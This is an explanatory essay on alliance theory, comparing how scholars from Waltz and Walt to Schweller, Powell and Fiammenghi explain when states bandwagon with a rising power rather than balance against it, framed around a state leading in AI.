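# Bandwagoning with a rapidly rising leader instead of balancing against it

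## What does it mean to bandwagon instead of balance?

In international relations, balancing and bandwagoning are opposite responses to another state's growing power. A state balances when it builds up arms or allies to check the stronger power, and bandwagons when it aligns with that power instead. Christopher McCallion, in an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. A small country facing a much stronger power can rarely build up enough on its own, so its choice is mostly about alignment, the pattern of support for one power or another that other governments come to expect from it, with or without a treaty.

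Whether most states balance or bandwagon affects how easily a rising power can expand. In *The Origins of Alliances*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (1987) asked whether each conquest makes the next one easier or provokes resistance that outgrows the conqueror's gains. If states balance, expansion defeats itself by creating opposition. If they bandwagon, each success attracts followers who make the next success more likely. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Randall Schweller (1994) used terms from systems theory to describe balancing as negative feedback, which pushes a system back towards where it was, and bandwagoning as positive feedback, like a ball rolling down a slope.

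Governments have risked war on guesses about whether other states will balance or bandwagon. France went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join in, but Austria-Hungary stayed neutral. Before the First World War, Germany's leaders dismissed the idea that Russia would ally with France or come to terms with Britain, and their own conduct then helped bring both about. An established power's guess also affects how much of the world it thinks it needs to defend. In 1947 Dean Acheson, then US under secretary of state, warned the cabinet that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe would feel the effects. His warning assumed that states tend to bandwagon. Someone who expected them to balance would worry much less about Greece, and might add that meddling there could unite the neighbours against whoever did it.

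The same question now arises about an AI leader, the state whose firms or government hold the most capable AI systems and the means of producing them. The candidates are the United States and China.

### Three definitions

The term "bandwagoning" entered alliance theory through Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), though Waltz credited it to Stephen Van Evera. Waltz's usage, as Schweller reports it, is the simplest of the three. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger coalition, and balancing means joining the weaker one, regardless of who is threatening whom.

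Walt's balance-of-threat theory replaces power with threat. The danger a state poses depends on its total power, its proximity, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. A state facing a significant external threat balances by allying with others against it, whereas bandwagoning "refers to alignment with the source of danger". In later work, Walt added that the bandwagoner makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role, and tolerates illegitimate acts by its new ally.

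These two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a small state joins a distant, friendly superpower against an aggressive neighbour of middling strength. Under Waltz's definition, this is bandwagoning because the state has joined the stronger side, but under Walt's it is balancing.

Schweller bases his definition of bandwagoning on ordinary usage. A bandwagon is a candidate, side or movement that "attracts adherents or amasses power by its momentum", and to climb aboard is to join the side that looks likely to win. The joiner may be frightened or resigned, but more often it wants something, as when delegates at an American party convention move to the probable nominee in the hope of favours later. In Schweller's account, states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get what they covet, so a state can bandwagon even when nobody is threatening it. He accepts that Waltz's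 definition fits ordinary usage, but objects that Walt's covers only joining out of resignation, as in the saying "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em".

Waltz and Schweller also differ in a way that matters when the leader is rising quickly. Waltz's test compares the coalitions' current strength, while Schweller's depends on which side is expected to win. A state could therefore bandwagon in Schweller's sense by joining a power that is still weaker today.

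Whether Italy bandwagoned in 1940 depends on the definition. Mussolini declared war on France that June, after Germany's victories in May had nearly decided the campaign. This counts as bandwagoning by Waltz's definition if power is measured in that month, but Schweller points out that Italy was on the weaker side after the United States actively entered the war, and was crushed for it. Read strictly, Walt's definition excludes Italy, because protection from Germany was not its main reason for fighting. Yet in a 1985 article Walt himself had listed Mussolini's declaration of war as an example of bandwagoning to share the spoils. Italy fits Schweller's own definition almost perfectly. Hitler had told the Italian foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, in 1936 that any future change in the Mediterranean balance must favour Italy, and Mussolini wanted the Mediterranean as an "Italian Lake". Schweller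 calls this "jackal bandwagoning", after the animal that follows a lion to eat what it leaves.

A researcher who uses Walt's definition will therefore collect only cases of threatened states and miss cases like Italy. This partly explains why scholars disagree about how common bandwagoning is. The narrow definition is still useful because it isolates one clear question, which is how a frightened state responds. Schweller's broader definition has less clear boundaries. His examples of states joining the "wave of the future" include the decolonisation of the 1950s and 1960s and the turn from communism to liberal democracy. In neither case is it obvious that countries were siding with a particular power rather than adopting an idea or copying their neighbours.

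From here on, bandwagoning means aligning with the stronger or rising side, out of fear or for gain. This covers Italy's case and that of a small state that gives in to a threatening neighbour and then supports it, but not the spread of an idea with no power behind it.

### Behaviours that resemble it

Capitulation is the concept closest to bandwagoning. Schweller uses its dictionary sense, surrendering or yielding to a dominant influence, and argues that support extracted by force is capitulation, not bandwagoning. Napoleon's settlement at Tilsit in 1807 shows the difference. Russia, which he had just beaten, bandwagoned and received a frontier on the Vistula, the offer of Finland and European Turkey, and an alliance. Prussia capitulated. It lost a third of its territory and nearly half of its subjects, and had to accept French garrisons until it paid an indemnity. Bandwagoning also depends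 on the leader's consent. Prussia's foreign minister had proposed a three-way alliance with France and Russia, but Napoleon rejected it.

Bandwagoning for reward is hard to separate from giving in to coercion, though. Russia accepted its rewards straight after a crushing defeat, and Schweller himself writes in a footnote that Napoleon "coerced" Holland, Denmark and Portugal into bandwagoning. It seems safer to treat the difference as one of degree, and to keep "capitulation" for states that gave in because they had no real alternative.

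Accommodation is a smaller commitment than bandwagoning, because the state adjusts its policy to a power's wishes without becoming its ally. During the Cold War, American officials feared the "Finlandization" of Western Europe, meaning that countries there would stay independent but, like Finland, take care not to offend Moscow. Walt blurs the distinction a little by describing bandwagoning as an "accommodation to pressure", but bandwagoning involves active help. An accommodating government drops a policy that the leader dislikes but does not send troops or join the leader's quarrels with others.

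Hedging means cooperating with a power while keeping the means to resist it or to turn to another. A hedger may trade with the leader and train with its forces, so it can look like an accommodating state, but it also keeps reserves such as its own forces, a second arms supplier, or a working relationship with the leader's rival. These cost money, but they are worth paying for when a government cannot yet tell what the rising power intends. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book on responses to China's rise, gives particular attention to the value of delay in such situations. Theorists have been slow to recognize this middle ground. *Revisiting Responses to Power Preponderance*, a working paper from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, criticizes a "fixation" on balancing and bandwagoning, as if states had no other approach to security.

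Some states try to stay out of the contest, which historians and political scientists call hiding. The exchange *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) describes hiding as a way to handle an external threat, typically used by the weakest states. Strong states can also stay out. Britain kept its distance from Europe in the later nineteenth century because its navy, its industry and the Channel made that safe.

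A buck-passing state wants the rising power stopped but leaves the balancing to others. A hiding state may have no view on who should win, or none that it dares to express. Buck-passing can be even harder to tell from bandwagoning than from hiding. Schweller asks whether the Soviet Union, in signing its 1939 pact with Nazi Germany, was joining the stronger side to divert an attack elsewhere or leaving France and Britain to do the fighting. He concludes that when a state aims to divert an attack, bandwagoning and buck-passing are virtually indistinguishable.

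### A scale from opposition to support

A government's motives are mostly hidden. What it signs, buys and votes for is easier to see, but scholars have not agreed on how to combine these actions into a measure of alignment. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, found more than 30 definitions of "alliance" in the literature and only two attempts, both dated, to classify alliances by objective indicators. Writers have described the relationship between China and Russia alone as a "limited partnership", an "axis of convenience" and an "ominous anti-American alliance".

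This scale is a rough tool for the same purpose, with five steps from opposing the leader to supporting it. Some of its signs are treaties, which differ in what they require. A neutrality pact binds a state to stay out of a fight, and a non-aggression pact binds it not to start one. An entente, as Martin Murphy describes it for the Heritage Foundation, commits its members to consult, and potentially to cooperate, in a crisis. A defence treaty promises military help. An exclusive supply commitment is a promise to buy an essential good only from the leader or its firms.

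| Step | Treaties and bases | Arms and supplies | Votes and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Active opposition | Defence treaty aimed at the leader; bases for its rival | Arms from the rival; ban on the leader's suppliers in sensitive sectors | Votes against the leader on its main disputes; joins sanctions against it |
| 2. Limited resistance | No treaty against the leader, but no bases for it either; military exercises with its rival | Arms build-up of its own; restrictions on the leader's suppliers | Votes against the leader on some disputes; joins few sanctions or none |
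| 3. Non-commitment | Neutrality pact or no pact; bases for neither side, or access for both | Arms and essential goods from both sides | Abstains; joins neither side's sanctions |
| 4. Accommodation | Entente or non-aggression pact with the leader; port visits but no permanent bases | Most arms and essential goods from the leader, with other suppliers still open | Avoids votes against the leader; refuses to join sanctions against it |
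| 5. Active support | Defence treaty with the leader; troops or bases for it | The leader's weapons as standard equipment; exclusive supply commitments | Votes with the leader; joins its sanctions against others |

Most of these signs have old precedents. Bavaria was at step five in 1805, when it supplied Napoleon with 20,000 troops in return for his promise to enlarge its power. Russia reached the same step two years later. In return for its rewards at Tilsit, it had to join the Continental System, Napoleon's embargo on British trade, which is a clear case of joining a leader's sanctions. Hungary joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's agreement with Japan against international communism, in February 1939 and left the League of Nations that April. Emperor Leopold I of Austria was at step three in 1671, when he signed a neutrality agreement with Louis XIV as France prepared to attack the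 Dutch, but did not ally with him. The small German states that Elman and colleagues discuss were around step two. In a crisis of 1785 they could not stop Prussia or Austria by force, so they appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own.

Balancing covers step one and much of step two, and bandwagoning proper is step five. Hiding is step three. Hedging and buck-passing are usually step three as well, though either can be step two or four. Capitulation can be step four or five, depending on what the victor demands.

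The signs will often conflict. A government may denounce the leader at the United Nations and equip its army with the leader's aircraft. In that case, bases, weapons and sanctions should count for more than votes, because they are costly and slow to reverse. Treaties fall somewhere in between. Korolev warns that relying on them can mislead, and prefers to look at actual military cooperation, because a pact signed in a hurry does not make two armies able to fight together. Supply is the hardest sign to interpret. Companies buying from the leader because its goods are cheapest reveals little about what their government intends, whereas a government that agrees to shut out the leader's competitors has made a political choice.

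A state's movement towards the leader as the leader's power grows is better evidence of bandwagoning than its alignment at a single moment. Korolev treats alignment as building through early, moderate and advanced stages. On that view, a state at step four may be halfway to joining the leader or may have gone as far as it ever will. A state that was already at step five before the leader began to rise has not bandwagoned with the rise, however loyal it is.

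Even then, a state's motive can be unclear. China entered the First World War on the side of Britain and France, and Schweller counts it as a bandwagoner. He says China wanted Britain and France to protect it from Japan and Russia. That resembles balancing, but Japan and Russia had also fought on the British and French side.

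## When does a weaker state join the stronger side?

Walt and Schweller disagree about when weaker states bandwagon because they disagree about why. Walt expects a threatened state to resist unless it is too weak or isolated to have much chance of success. Schweller expects dissatisfied states to join a rising power willingly, for a share of what it wins. Other scholars focus on rulers, who may fear a coup more than an invasion.

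### The four sources of threat

In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Walt argues that states weigh danger as well as power when they choose allies, which explains why they sometimes join the stronger side when a simple balance of power would predict the opposite. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States came in, the side opposing Germany had 51.7 per cent. In Walt's view, Germany was weaker than its enemies combined, but its conduct made it more frightening than any of them. The stronger side also attracted allies in the Cold War. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet most of Western Europe allied with the Americans.

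Walt traces the danger to four sources. One is aggregate power, the sum of a state's resources, including its economy and political cohesion. A powerful state can punish enemies but also protect and pay friends, so power alone may attract allies as easily as it repels them.

Proximity matters because force is harder to use at a distance. Walt cites Kautilya, the ancient Indian writer on statecraft, who advised a conqueror to treat the kings on his border as enemies and the kings beyond them as friends. Neighbours also have more to quarrel about, such as the border.

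Offensive capability, the part of a state's power that can threaten other countries' territory, can affect strong and weak states in opposite ways. Where attack is easier than defence, Walt expects great powers to balance vigorously and weak states to bandwagon more often, because an ally's help may arrive too late to save them. King Leopold of Belgium used this argument to defend his country's neutrality between the world wars. He said that an ally's help, however quick, would come only after an invader had struck.

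The last source of threat is perceived intentions. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi was a small power, but the United States and France took military action against it in the 1980s, and many other countries imposed sanctions. Great powers can escape opposition if they seem benign. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, wrote that Britain had no objection in theory to a dominant group in Europe that favoured peace. Britain resisted only when the dominant power turned aggressive.

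Walt gives no formula for combining the four sources of threat. He concedes that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but replies that the balance of power is too. This is a weakness because when a state joins a powerful neighbour, a defender of the theory can say afterwards that the neighbour must have looked friendly. The theory is easiest to test when there is evidence of what the government feared before it chose a side.

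The Cold War figures have a similar problem, because most states that sided with Washington were joining the stronger coalition, which is also what we would expect if states bandwagon for gain. Some wanted the money too. Walt himself quotes a French director of the World Bank as saying of the early Cold War, "We must keep up this indispensable Communist scare."

### Why Walt expects balancing, and when he does not

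In a 1985 article, quoted in the reading notes *Walt* (2008), Walt gives two reasons why states usually balance. First, it is safer to join partners who cannot easily dominate their allies, because allying with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", and a state that waits too long to check a potential hegemon may lose the chance. Second, a newcomer has more influence on the more vulnerable side, which needs its help more.

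Glenn Snyder (1991) points out in *Alliances, balance, and stability* that Walt later came to treat balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types that real behaviour only approximates. A state could align with one side and still keep cordial relations with the other. Allowing for this behaviour, which comes close to hedging, makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove.

According to Walt, a state is somewhat more likely to bandwagon instead of balancing when it is too weak to affect the result, when it has no credible allies, or when the outcome is no longer in doubt.

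A weak state adds little to a defensive coalition but can still provoke the leader by joining one. Because it cannot provide its own security, it may side with the strong power and hope that others will stop that power. But weakness does not always lead to bandwagoning, and some small or vulnerable states have drawn together when facing a stronger neighbour. The members of ASEAN, a Southeast Asian regional association, cooperated more closely after the Americans left Vietnam and Vietnam occupied Cambodia. The Gulf monarchies formed the Gulf Cooperation Council after Iran's revolution.

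Finland accommodated Moscow after 1945 because it lacked a credible ally. In 1947 the Western powers accepted armistice terms that had left the Soviet Union predominant in Finland. Urho Kekkonen, later Finland's president, argued that a great power's ally on the Russian border would have to be constantly on guard, would be overrun first, and would have no say over war or peace. Balancing also requires allies that can coordinate. Walt suggests that Rome's hegemony lasted partly because its enemies found it hard to act together, and that hegemony in Europe became less likely once Renaissance states had developed regular diplomacy.

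When the outcome of a war is no longer in doubt, a weaker state can join the winner and gain at little risk, while resisting achieves nothing. Walt also notes that winning coalitions tend to break up afterwards. Austria and Prussia fell out soon after defeating Denmark in 1864, as did the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. He reads this as a return to balancing once the common threat has gone.

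The three conditions are likely to develop together when one power grows much faster than the rest. Its neighbours become weaker by comparison, its rivals become less useful as allies, and more governments conclude that the outcome is settled. Walt's theory can therefore predict widespread bandwagoning, even though he thinks it is rare.

### Evidence from the Middle East and Southwest Asia

Walt's main evidence in *The Origins of Alliances* is a set of 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, which involved 86 decisions by individual governments. He found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. Stuenkel (2013), in *Book review*, agrees that threat explains these alliances better than shared ideology, foreign aid or political penetration, meaning attempts to manipulate another country's politics from within. Walt concluded that economic and military aid alone had little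 effect on which allies states chose, although it could strengthen an existing alliance.

The Middle East is a favourable place to find balancing, though. Snyder notes in his review that the world was divided between two superpowers, and that the region's governments preferred superpower support to alliances with one another, as Walt recognised. A government that felt threatened could usually ask Washington or Moscow for help, so Walt's condition that an ally be available was nearly always met. His results are much weaker evidence about a world with only one provider of protection.

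*Unity in Action*, a later study of Middle Eastern alignments, questions how Walt handles threat and ideology. It applies factor analysis, a statistical method that groups states whose behaviour tends to change together, to records of events between governments from 1948 to 1978 and from 1966 to 1993. The strength and duration of Arab alignments against Israel suggest that ideology mattered more than Walt allowed. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things, since Arab governments could oppose Israel together for decades while their alliances with one another formed and collapsed.

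Walt's study of Southwest Asia covers the policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. He again found that threat explained their alignments better than power did, but four countries are too few to show how common balancing is. The study is more useful for its detail, and Iran in 1946 is the most revealing case.

Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran after the war, and separatist republics had appeared in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, went to Moscow in March and rejected an offer to withdraw from only some of the occupied areas. He agreed to an oil deal but made it conditional on a complete withdrawal and on approval by a parliament that could not be elected while the troops remained. Parliament later rejected the deal. In August, Qavam brought three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into his cabinet. By September he had decided that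 conciliation was failing, and in October the Tudeh ministers left the cabinet. The United States announced a sale of military equipment worth several million dollars only afterwards, on 28 October.

Walt sees this as a weak state balancing with hardly any outside help. Some historians give more credit to the American ambassador, George Allen, who pressed Qavam to act against the Tudeh on 11 October. Walt replies that, by Allen's own admission, Washington had answered Qavam's appeals by advising him to depend on the United Nations. The evidence supports Walt's view that Iran was promised little, but Iranian leaders were eager for a promise. Between August and the end of September, they asked Allen at least four times what American or UN assistance would mean in practice. A researcher who looked only at August 1946, however, would have classified Iran as accommodating the Soviet Union.

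### Joining for profit

Schweller objects that Walt's definition of bandwagoning leaves out states that join for gain, and the same objection applies to Walt's cases. Every state in the two regions Walt studied faced external threats throughout the period. Schweller compares this to studying people in a burning house, nearly all of whom will run for the exits whatever they would otherwise prefer. He thinks a harder test would be whether a state that nobody directly threatens still balances to protect its long-term security.

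Dylan Motin's recent book on bandwagoning examines seven countries that joined Beijing or Moscow: Armenia, Belarus, Cambodia, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan and Serbia. Haym, in *Review*, praises Motin for acknowledging that North Korea does not fit his expectations. But because all seven countries bandwagoned, we can't tell from them whether other states in the same position resisted.

Schweller distinguishes several kinds of bandwagoning, and the leader's role differs in each. One is jackal bandwagoning, in which a state joins the stronger side for a share of the gains, as Italy did in 1940. England had done the same in 1670, when Charles II agreed to attack the Dutch alongside Louis XIV in return for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. A leader that is already stronger than its opponents may not need the jackal's army. It mainly needs to stop a larger coalition from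 forming, and it can pay other states to stay out. A jackal may also want its share so that it can resist the leader if the leader later turns on it.

"Piling on" means joining the winning side once a war is practically decided. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War, but the Allies had decided that only countries that had declared war by 1 March 1945 could attend the conference that would organise the United Nations. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February. A winning coalition can therefore attract followers without threatening to attack them, by controlling admission to an institution they consider too important to miss.

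In "wave of the future" bandwagoning, governments or their publics join a side because they expect it to prevail. Schweller claims that the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won over more countries than Soviet military pressure ever could. He gives no count of such countries, and the effect of prestige is hard to separate from the effects of aid and ideology. Still, a technological lead matters most directly in this kind of bandwagoning, because a visible success changes what governments expect before it changes anything on a battlefield.

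Schweller's last form is contagion, or the domino effect, in which an outside event sets off a chain reaction among closely linked countries. His most hopeful example is the 1993 accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, after which Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were reportedly seeking similar agreements. Jordan signed a peace treaty the next year, but Syria and Lebanon did not do so in the 1990s. One country's decision can make it easier for its neighbours to do the same, but each still has its own disputes to settle.

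### What the state wants

Schweller's own theory, which he calls balance of interests, starts from a state's goals. Let *x* be the cost that a state would pay to gain more of what it values, and *y* the cost that it would pay to defend what it already has. Its interest is then *x* − *y*. A negative result describes a status quo state, which is content with what it has, and a positive result describes a revisionist state, which wants to change the existing order in its favour. From the most satisfied to the least, Schweller divides states into four animals:

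| Type | What it will pay for | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | A high price to defend, a low price to gain | Balances, or leaves the balancing to others |
| Lamb | A low price for either | Appeases, joins the winning side, or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | A high price to defend, a higher one to gain | Follows a stronger power for a share |
| Wolf | Far more to gain than to defend | Takes great risks to expand, and leads the bandwagon |

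Schweller's lambs are weak states, and their weakness can be internal. A country may be a lamb because its institutions lack legitimacy, its people are deeply divided, or they disagree about which civilisation they belong to. Lambs do not always bandwagon. Some keep their distance from states in more immediate danger, hoping to be "eaten last". This gamble can be sensible because the aggressor may exhaust itself, quarrel with its partners or lose support at home, and each conquest gives other great powers a stronger reason to intervene.

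Schweller's theory also applies to the whole system. The order is stable when status quo states are much stronger than revisionist ones, and it will eventually change when the revisionists are stronger. Status quo states will join the side defending the existing order even when that side is stronger. So when a new power rises, Schweller first asks how many states dislike the present order, and then whether the rising power offers to change it in their favour.

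The formula gives a score of −1 both to a state with *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 and to a state with *x* = 8 and *y* = 9. The first looks like a lamb, but the second would fight hard for what it has and almost as hard for more, so the size of *x* and *y* matters as well as the difference between them. The explanation can also become circular if a scholar infers a state's type from its behaviour. Schweller classes France in the 1930s as a lamb, though it was a great power, and it is not clear that anyone would have done so before seeing how it responded to Hitler.

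### Rulers who face threats at home

Deborah Larson focuses on what a state's rulers stand to lose, whereas Walt and Schweller mostly treat the state itself as the decision-maker. According to Schweller, she argues that Walt cannot explain why states in similar positions respond in opposite ways, with some strong states bandwagoning and some weak ones balancing. Larson measures a state's strength partly by the legitimacy of its elite and the solidity of its institutions, and she assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power.

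On this view, joining a threatening great power can help a weak regime survive. The great power may stop supporting subversion, which weakens the regime's rivals at home, and may send economic assistance. The regime can also gain some prestige from its new partner, so that opponents think resistance is hopeless. The government may become safer even as the country loses independence.

Steven David calls a related behaviour omnibalancing. Leaders in what was then called the Third World had to consider threats from inside and outside their countries together, and they sometimes appeased a less dangerous enemy to resist a worse one. If a hostile superpower supports rebels who might overthrow a government, the government can cut off that support by aligning with the superpower. It appears to be bandwagoning with the superpower, but it is balancing against the rebels. David classes the realignments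 of Egypt towards the United States and Ethiopia towards the Soviet Union in the 1970s as omnibalancing, because neither country appeased its main threat.

Schweller thinks Walt had the stronger case in this debate. Regimes without legitimacy or working institutions are weak states by Walt's own measures, so his theory already expects them to bandwagon more often. A ruler who gives in to a secondary enemy to defeat the main one is also balancing against the most dangerous threat, as Walt says states do. None of Walt's critics had surveyed as many alliances as he had in the Middle East and Southwest Asia, the kind of region they said he could not explain.

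The first answer is convincing within its limits, but the second concedes a lot. If "threat" includes coups and rebellions, then a government that submits to a hostile superpower can count as balancing. That may describe its motives fairly, but for the superpower's rivals, the country has still changed sides. Larson and David also identify a factor that the balance of military power does not show. Two countries with the same army and the same neighbour may choose differently because only one of their governments could survive a confrontation.

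### Powell's third state

Robert Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), treats alignment as a game among three states, one of which can attack. If it attacks another, the third state can join the victim, join the attacker, or wait. Each victor's share of the gains depends on its power relative to its partners. Powell found no general tendency to balance.

The third state faces a dilemma because of how the victors divide the gains. It is more likely to win if it joins the stronger side, but it would then share the gains with a powerful partner and receive less than if it won with the weaker side.

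A simplified example, with invented numbers rather than Powell's equations, shows how close the choice can be. Suppose the attacker has a strength of 5, the victim 3, and the third state 2. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, its chance of winning is its share of the total strength on both sides, and the winners divide everything in proportion to their strength.

- **Bandwagoning:** the third state has a 7/10 chance of winning and then receives 2/7 of the total, for an expected share of 20 per cent.
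- **Balancing:** it has a 5/10 chance of winning and then receives 2/5, which is also 20 per cent.
- **Waiting:** if the winner absorbs the loser's strength, the third state faces a power of 8 with its own strength of 2, and can again expect 20 per cent.

Bandwagoning and balancing tie whatever the three states' strengths are. If the strengths are *a*, *b* and *c*, bandwagoning gives (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*) × *c*/(*a* + *c*), which simplifies to *c*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). Balancing simplifies to the same expression. The choice therefore depends on assumptions beyond relative strength.

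Waiting has an advantage because only a state that stays out avoids the losses of fighting. It becomes even more attractive if the winner does not absorb the loser's strength, since the third state's expected share then rises to about 33 per cent. Buck-passers hope for this outcome, but it does not occur if the leader grows stronger with each victory.

The best choice also depends on how well armies combine, which economists call returns to scale. If two armies fighting together are 50 per cent stronger than the sum of their separate strengths, the third state gets 24 per cent by balancing, about 22 per cent by bandwagoning and still 20 per cent by waiting. But a one-sided war may be short and do less damage. If the third state loses one percentage point to the war when it bandwagons and five when it balances, bandwagoning becomes the best choice, at about 21 per cent against 19 for balancing.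 These differences are small enough that a modest change in the losses from war would reverse them.

Comparing averages also leaves out risk. In the first version of the example, the bandwagoner has a 70 per cent chance of a small share, and the balancer has a 50 per cent chance of a larger one. A government that cares most about avoiding destruction will prefer to bandwagon, while one that cares most about its independence afterwards may prefer to balance. This resembles Schweller's disagreement with Waltz, who thought secondary states were both safer and more appreciated on the weaker side.

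In the example, the leader may promise a generous reward, but the joiner can keep only what its own strength will secure. Schweller's bandwagoners expect more than that, so they need some reason to believe that the leader will keep its promise.

### One small state, several predictions

The theories give different predictions for a hypothetical small state next to a fast-growing power that has a large army suited to attack but has made no demands. The growing power's main rival is overseas, is still somewhat stronger, and offers the small state an alliance. The small state claims no other state's territory, and its government is secure. A different change in these conditions would reverse each theory's prediction.

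| Theory | Prediction | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz: balance of power | Sides with the growing power while that is the weaker side | The growing power overtakes its rival |
| Walt: balance of threat | Accepts the rival's alliance, because the neighbour is close and well armed | The rival's help stops being credible, or the neighbour's victory looks certain |
| Schweller: balance of interests | Keeps its distance or appeases the neighbour, as a lamb would | The state acquires ambitions that the neighbour offers to satisfy |
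| Larson: regime survival | Has no domestic reason to join the neighbour | The government loses legitimacy and needs outside support |
| David: omnibalancing | Responds to the neighbour as its main threat, since it has none at home | The neighbour begins to arm a rebellion, and joining it would end the supply |
| Powell: alignment game | Waits if fighting is costly and the winner will gain little strength | Combined forces become much more effective, or a one-sided war becomes cheap |

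## Does it matter how fast the leader is rising?

A government choosing sides has to consider how strong the leader will be in a few years as well as how strong it is now. The leader's growth rate matters because faster growth leaves other states less time between becoming alarmed and losing the chance to resist. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Davide Fiammenghi tries to locate both points.

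### The security curve

Fiammenghi argues that as a state's power grows, its security first rises, then falls, then rises again. Power here means the state's share of the capabilities in the international system, and security means its probability of survival.

While a state is weak, more power makes it safer. Its allies welcome the extra strength, and it becomes a more attractive partner. Its rivals don't unite, because the danger is too small to justify coordinating.

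Later, the leader's alliance becomes strong enough to deter attack, and its allies gain little from further growth. Meanwhile the leader's control over them keeps increasing, until some fear it more than they fear the enemy and leave. Their departure encourages the leader's rivals, and neutral states start to worry about their own fate if one side wins outright. The security threshold is the point after which more power makes the leader less safe. Germany was more secure in 1887, at the centre of Bismarck's web of treaties, than in 1905, when it was much stronger but Britain, France and Russia were turning against it.

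If the leader keeps growing anyway, it may reach the absolute security threshold, the point at which no coalition could defeat it. Other states therefore join it, and its security rises again. Fiammenghi's examples are Macedonia and Rome, whose potential strength was too great for the Greek city-states even combined.

The curve describes what happens to the leader, which may not reflect what most states do. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but their choices affected France's security much less than those of Austria, Britain and Russia. Small states may therefore bandwagon throughout the middle stage while a few large states balance.

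### How well grounded are the thresholds?

Fiammenghi puts the security threshold at about one third of the system's military capabilities. He takes this figure from Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of balancing among Europe's great powers, and applies it only to continental powers. He admits that it may look "relatively arbitrary" and expects further research to adjust it.

The absolute threshold has a firmer logical basis. A state with more than 50 per cent of all capabilities is stronger than all the others combined. The threshold should be somewhat lower, though, because forming and running an alliance always takes resources, as the political scientist William Wohlforth points out. Fiammenghi therefore settles on about 45 per cent, the share at which Thompson describes a system as nearly unipolar (dominated by one power). The five-point reduction isn't based on a measurement of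 how much coalitions lose through poor coordination.

The range between the thresholds matters because the leader becomes harder to balance as its share rises. At a one-third share, the leader is half as strong as everyone else combined, so a coalition with half of the others' capabilities could match it. At 45 per cent, the coalition would need 82 per cent of them. States that change sides both weaken the coalition and strengthen the leader. A leader with a third of the total needs followers with another 17 per cent to reach half, while a leader with 45 per cent needs followers with only 5 per cent.

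Fiammenghi also argues that the security threshold should be higher when there are two great powers instead of several, so the one-third figure may be too low for the United States and China. He adds that nuclear weapons and international institutions may flatten the curve or make it steeper, and for European states today he would draw a flat line.

The United States shows how hard Fiammenghi's thresholds are to test. He argues that it had already passed the 45 per cent threshold by 2011, which would make balancing futile. But he also writes that American power is not the main reason Europeans fail to balance, since they do not see the United States as a threat. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so Europe's inaction can't confirm the 45 per cent figure. Fiammenghi warns against raising the threshold whenever expected balancing fails to appear.

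### How long the window lasts

The curve has no time variable, and a state can move along it in either direction or stand still. To turn it into a timetable, we need a growth rate. Let *r* be the leader's capability divided by everyone else's combined. At a one-third share *r* is 0.5, and at 45 per cent it is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. It therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.636. If the leader outgrows the rest by *g* a year, as a continuous rate, the time this takes is

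*t* = ln(1.636)/*g* ≈ 0.49/*g*

| The leader's growth advantage (*g*) | Years from one third to 45 per cent | Years from one third to 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| 10 per cent a year | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 30 per cent a year | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The rate *g* is the leader's growth rate minus that of the rest, so a leader growing at 12 per cent while the rest grow at 2 per cent belongs in the second row. No large economy has sustained the growth advantage in the third row.

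The most doubtful assumption is that economic growth becomes military capability without delay. Governments have to build weapons and train people to use them, and may prefer to spend the money on something else. If everyone's armed forces lag behind their economies by the same three years, the leader reaches both thresholds three years later, so the window stays the same length but the others have more warning. It makes a bigger difference if the leader converts only part of its economic advantage into military advantage. If its military advantage grows only a third as fast as its economic advantage, a 30 per cent economic lead gives the others 4.9 years instead of 1.6.

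The calculation also assumes that the others do not respond by arming faster. If they raise the annual growth rate of their own forces by five percentage points, the window doubles to almost ten years against a leader with a 10 per cent growth advantage, but lengthens by only about four months against one with a 30 per cent advantage.

The answer depends heavily on where balancing starts. If other states become alarmed only when the leader has 40 per cent of the total, the window at a 10 per cent advantage shrinks from about five years to two. The timetable is therefore best used to compare fast and slow rises, not to forecast dates.

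### Why speed might favour joining

Fiammenghi mentions speed directly only once, writing that balancing will have failed if a would-be hegemon rises too rapidly for others to organise effective opposition. Rearmament takes years. According to *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Britain and France hoped their programmes would let them confront Germany more successfully in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938. A four-year programme would just fit into the window at a 10 per cent advantage, but at 30 per cent the window would close before the programme was half finished.

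The same book uses formal models to argue that states are more tempted to delay balancing than to leave it to other states. Waiting saves money and may reveal whether the leader is really dangerous. A government facing a slow riser can safely wait a year or two, but the same delay against a very fast one could use up most of the time it has to resist.

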